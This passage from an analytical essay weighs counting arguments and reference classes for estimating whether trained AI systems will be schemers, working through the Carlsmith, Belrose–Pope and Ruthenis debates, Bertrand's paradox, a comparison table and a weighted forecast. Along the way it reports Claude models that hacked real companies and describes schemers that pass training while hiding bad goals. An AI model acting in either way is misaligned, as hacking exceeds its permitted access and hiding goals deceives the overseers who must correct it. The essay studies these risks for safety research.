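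Carlsmith relies on what he calls the "hazy" counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so unless someone can explain why training would avoid them all, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He admits that the argument is informal and unprincipled, but it accounts for a good part of his estimate of a roughly 25% chance that training goal-directed AIs with ordinary methods would produce schemers.

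### An argument that proves too much

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, also reject the hazy version. They point out that similar reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalise to examples they haven't seen, because there are far more ways to get the training examples right and everything else wrong than to get everything right.

One example is a network that learns to add numbers of up to four digits, training on only 992 of the 100 million possible problems. About 10^430,096,561 different ways of answering the full set agree with all 992 training answers. Only about 1 in 10^185,000,000 of these also gets more than half of the other problems right. Yet real networks trained on those 992 problems generalise to new ones.

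Networks can do well on their training examples and still do badly on new ones. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained some to do this. These networks were right less than 53% of the time on new examples, where guessing would give 50%, while one trained in the ordinary way was right 98.5% of the time. The bad networks had weights quite close to those of the good one, but ordinary training didn't produce them.

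Belrose and Pope object to the principle of indifference, which gives every outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. Dice land on each face equally often because people make them that way. The principle's results generally depend on how one divides up the outcomes, so anyone who divides them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" will give everything a 50% chance. Belrose and Pope put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1%.

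The best reply, which Hubinger and Byrnes both made in discussions of the essay, is that Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things. Training adjusts a network's weights, and many different settings of the weights produce the same behaviour, usually many more for simple behaviour than for complicated behaviour.

A toy example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose 20 on-off switches determine how a network behaves, which gives 1,048,576 possible settings. If the first five switches are off, the network follows one simple rule, however the other 15 are set. Each of the remaining settings gives a different complicated rule. The simple rule is one of 1,015,809 rules, but 32,768 settings produce it.

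Suppose training consists of ten yes-or-no questions, which the simple rule answers correctly and the complicated rules get right only by luck. About 992 of the complicated rules will answer all ten correctly. Counting rules gives the simple one a 1 in 993 chance of being the one training produces, while counting settings gives it a 97% chance.

Counting settings therefore correctly predicts that networks generalise, but its implications for an AI's goals are less clear. Byrnes argues that it can favour schemers, because "the goal is helpfulness" takes longer to specify than "the goal is" followed by whatever happens to be there, and almost any such goal would be terrible. Good behaviour in training wouldn't eliminate these goals, since a sufficiently capable schemer gives the right answers whatever its goal. Unlike a network that has only memorised its training examples, which fails on new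 ones, a schemer can pass those too.

A participant in the same discussion asked what the counting still adds once simpler goals get more weight. If a coin lands heads 600 times out of 1,000, almost every possible value for its bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that its bias is close to 0.6. The participant also mentioned a program trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, which learned to go right instead of to get the coin. Moving the coin to random places in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed this, even though a huge number of strange goals would have fitted those levels too.

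Byrnes accepts that counting gives almost no evidence of catastrophe if something else already rules out scheming. The main question is therefore whether training produces systems that understand their situation and plan ahead well enough to scheme. The game-playing program certainly couldn't scheme, but a future AI that ran a company might be able to, and we can't determine by counting whether it would.

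### Three answers to one question

A 19th-century puzzle called Bertrand's paradox helps explain why counting settles so little. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the edge, and then draw a random straight line from one point on the circle to another. What is the chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle? *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives three ways to choose the line:

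| What one picks at random | Chance that the line is longer |
|---|---|
| The two ends of the line | 1/3 |
| A point along a radius, with the line crossing the radius there at a right angle | 1/2 |
| The midpoint of the line, anywhere inside the circle | 1/4 |

All three methods are random, and the question has no answer until someone specifies which one to use. The post compares a count of possible goals to a Mercator map, on which Greenland looks almost as big as Africa.

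One reader objected that this doesn't remove the danger, because friendly goals will occupy a tiny part of the space of possible goals, however that space is laid out, unless a lot of specific information about what people want is built in. The post's author answered with an example from biology. Only a tiny fraction of the possible sets of DNA that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, and most would produce blobs of brain. But evolution readily produces legs, and nobody yet knows whether developers can make "doesn't kill us" an equally common result of training.

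The reader's objection is right about undirected processes. If nothing in training favoured human survival, it would be foolish to expect an AI to care about it. But training contains a lot of specific information about people, both in the text models learn from and in the scores graders give. The same reader agreed that nearly all the work is figuring out how the details of training change the odds that an AI will care about human survival.

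Counting known or possible minds isn't enough to tell us how likely a future AI is to be benign. We also need at least a rough model of the process that will produce it. The optimist's 100% would be a good estimate if that process closely resembled human upbringing or the training of today's chatbots, and the pessimist's tiny fraction would be a good one if it selected goals at random.

### Whether current AIs are relevant

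One reason to compare future AI with current models is that they come from the process most like the one that will produce it. Ruthenis (2023), in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, argues that current models belong to a different class from the systems described in older warnings about AI. Those systems would model the world and pursue goals in it as people do, but with more power and different values. Only humans and some human groups are known to model the world and pursue goals in this way.

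Pinker found human minds reassuring, but Ruthenis finds them frightening. People have used superior intelligence to outwit and dominate others, and groups whose beliefs an outsider could barely tell apart have tried to exterminate each other. Ruthenis also calls people an existence proof, but of systems that can steer the world towards their goals and are often in vicious conflict.

Ruthenis thought language models would remain basically safe even at a thousand times their size, as long as developers kept the same training setup. But Ruthenis also thought they would never invent new fields or revolutionise technology, because the limitation that made them safe also made them unoriginal. Developers were trying to remove this limitation, and Ruthenis feared that one of them would succeed with some small change to the design and still believe that language models were safe.

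Greenblatt objected that an AI no more intelligent than people could still transform the world if it were cheap to run and 100 times as fast, so systems well short of Ruthenis's dangerous class matter too. He also thought there was about a 15% chance that AI agents would be able to do all research while still having to do any serious plotting in writing, where people could read it. In that case, some of what researchers learn from the written reasoning of current models would apply to those agents. Another reader thought this scenario much more likely. Greenblatt agreed that the good behaviour of ordinary chatbots is weak evidence about much more powerful systems, but thought that carefully designed experiments on current models could teach us a lot. Ruthenis conceded that the title might have been too strong, but mostly stood by it.

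The position is harder to defend now than it was in 2023. AI systems have proved major open results in mathematics, which comes close to what Ruthenis said language models would never do. Either those systems belong to the dangerous class, and their behaviour is evidence about it, or originality and danger are less closely linked than Ruthenis thought. The Claude models that broke into real companies are also relevant because they improvised for hours in pursuit of a goal in the real world.

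Ruthenis could fairly answer that developers have added a great deal of reinforcement learning since then, which is the kind of change the essay warned about. That helps explain the new behaviour, but it also means that current models now provide relevant data. I still think, more narrowly, that good behaviour by systems that couldn't take over is weak evidence about systems that could.

### The cases side by side

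Four questions help us judge how much an example can contribute to an estimate for future AI. Did something like AI training produce the agent? Did the agent have a real chance to dominate others? How did we learn of the case? How capable was the agent?

| Case | Did something like AI training produce it? | Real chance to dominate? | How we come to see it | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | No, though models learn from their writing | Almost never | Close to a large random sample | Human |
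| Presidents at their term limits | No | Some, within one country | Nearly complete count, but of people who sought power | Human, with a state behind them |
| People with farm animals | No | Yes, almost total | In plain view everywhere | Far above the animals |
| Tame foxes | Partly, since people selected for tested behaviour | No | Complete count | Far below their breeders |
| Today's companies | No | Rarely, because governments prevent it | Mostly survivors | Above individuals at many tasks |
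| East India Company | No | Yes, in India | Famous because it was extreme | Similar to a state |
| Governments | No | Yes, over their own citizens | Mostly survivors | Above most companies |
| Released AI models | Yes, an early version | No | Developers screen them first | Above people at some tasks, below at others |
| Claude models that hacked real companies | Yes | No | Accidents that Anthropic searched for | Same |
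| Models trained on insecure code | Yes, plus unusual extra training | No | Researchers built them | Same |

No row has a plain "yes" in both of the first two columns, because none of these agents both came from machine training and had a real chance to dominate people. Many of the disagreements in this debate are about which column matters more. Garriga-Alonso relies mainly on the first when he expects good behaviour to continue, while people who cite how humans treat chickens as a reason to worry rely on the second.

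We can't combine the records of chatbots and presidents to predict how powerful chatbots would behave, because each case matches in only one column. But the cases do show which changes to look out for. The cases of presidents and laboratory leaders suggest that behaviour can get worse as power grows, and the fox case suggests that selection can produce a real change in disposition when the animals don't understand the test. We would need evidence about trained systems to know whether either pattern holds for AI.

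### Dividing confidence between classes

A forecaster who can't decide between two classes doesn't have to choose one. Suppose the forecaster gives 60% weight to the idea that future AIs will belong to a class in which 95% are benign, perhaps because their human starting point survives further training. The other 40% goes to a class in which only 20% are benign, perhaps because search has taken over. These numbers are invented, but the method is standard:

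0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.65

If the forecaster reverses the weights, the answer falls to 50%:

0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.50

Only the weights have changed; the AI and the base rate in each class are the same. Every ten percentage points of weight moved between the two classes changes the estimated chance of a benign AI by 7.5 points. The forecaster would need to put about 93% of the weight on the safer class to reach 90%, and no weighting could give more than 95%.

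The 65% figure also doesn't show how closely the outcomes for different systems are linked. Suppose developers train ten of these AIs separately. If each had an independent 65% chance of being benign, all ten would be benign only about 1.3% of the time. But if the forecaster's uncertainty is about which class they all belong to, the chance is 0.6 × 0.95^10, or about 36%, because failures would mostly occur together, as they do with copies of one model.

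Learning whether the first of the ten systems is benign would be much more informative than further argument about the weights. If it is benign, the weight on the safer class would rise from 60% to about 88%, and the chance that the next system is benign would rise to 86%. If it is not, the weight would fall to about 9% and the chance to 26%. Both revisions require people to be able to tell whether the system is benign, and the second also requires them to still be in control afterwards.
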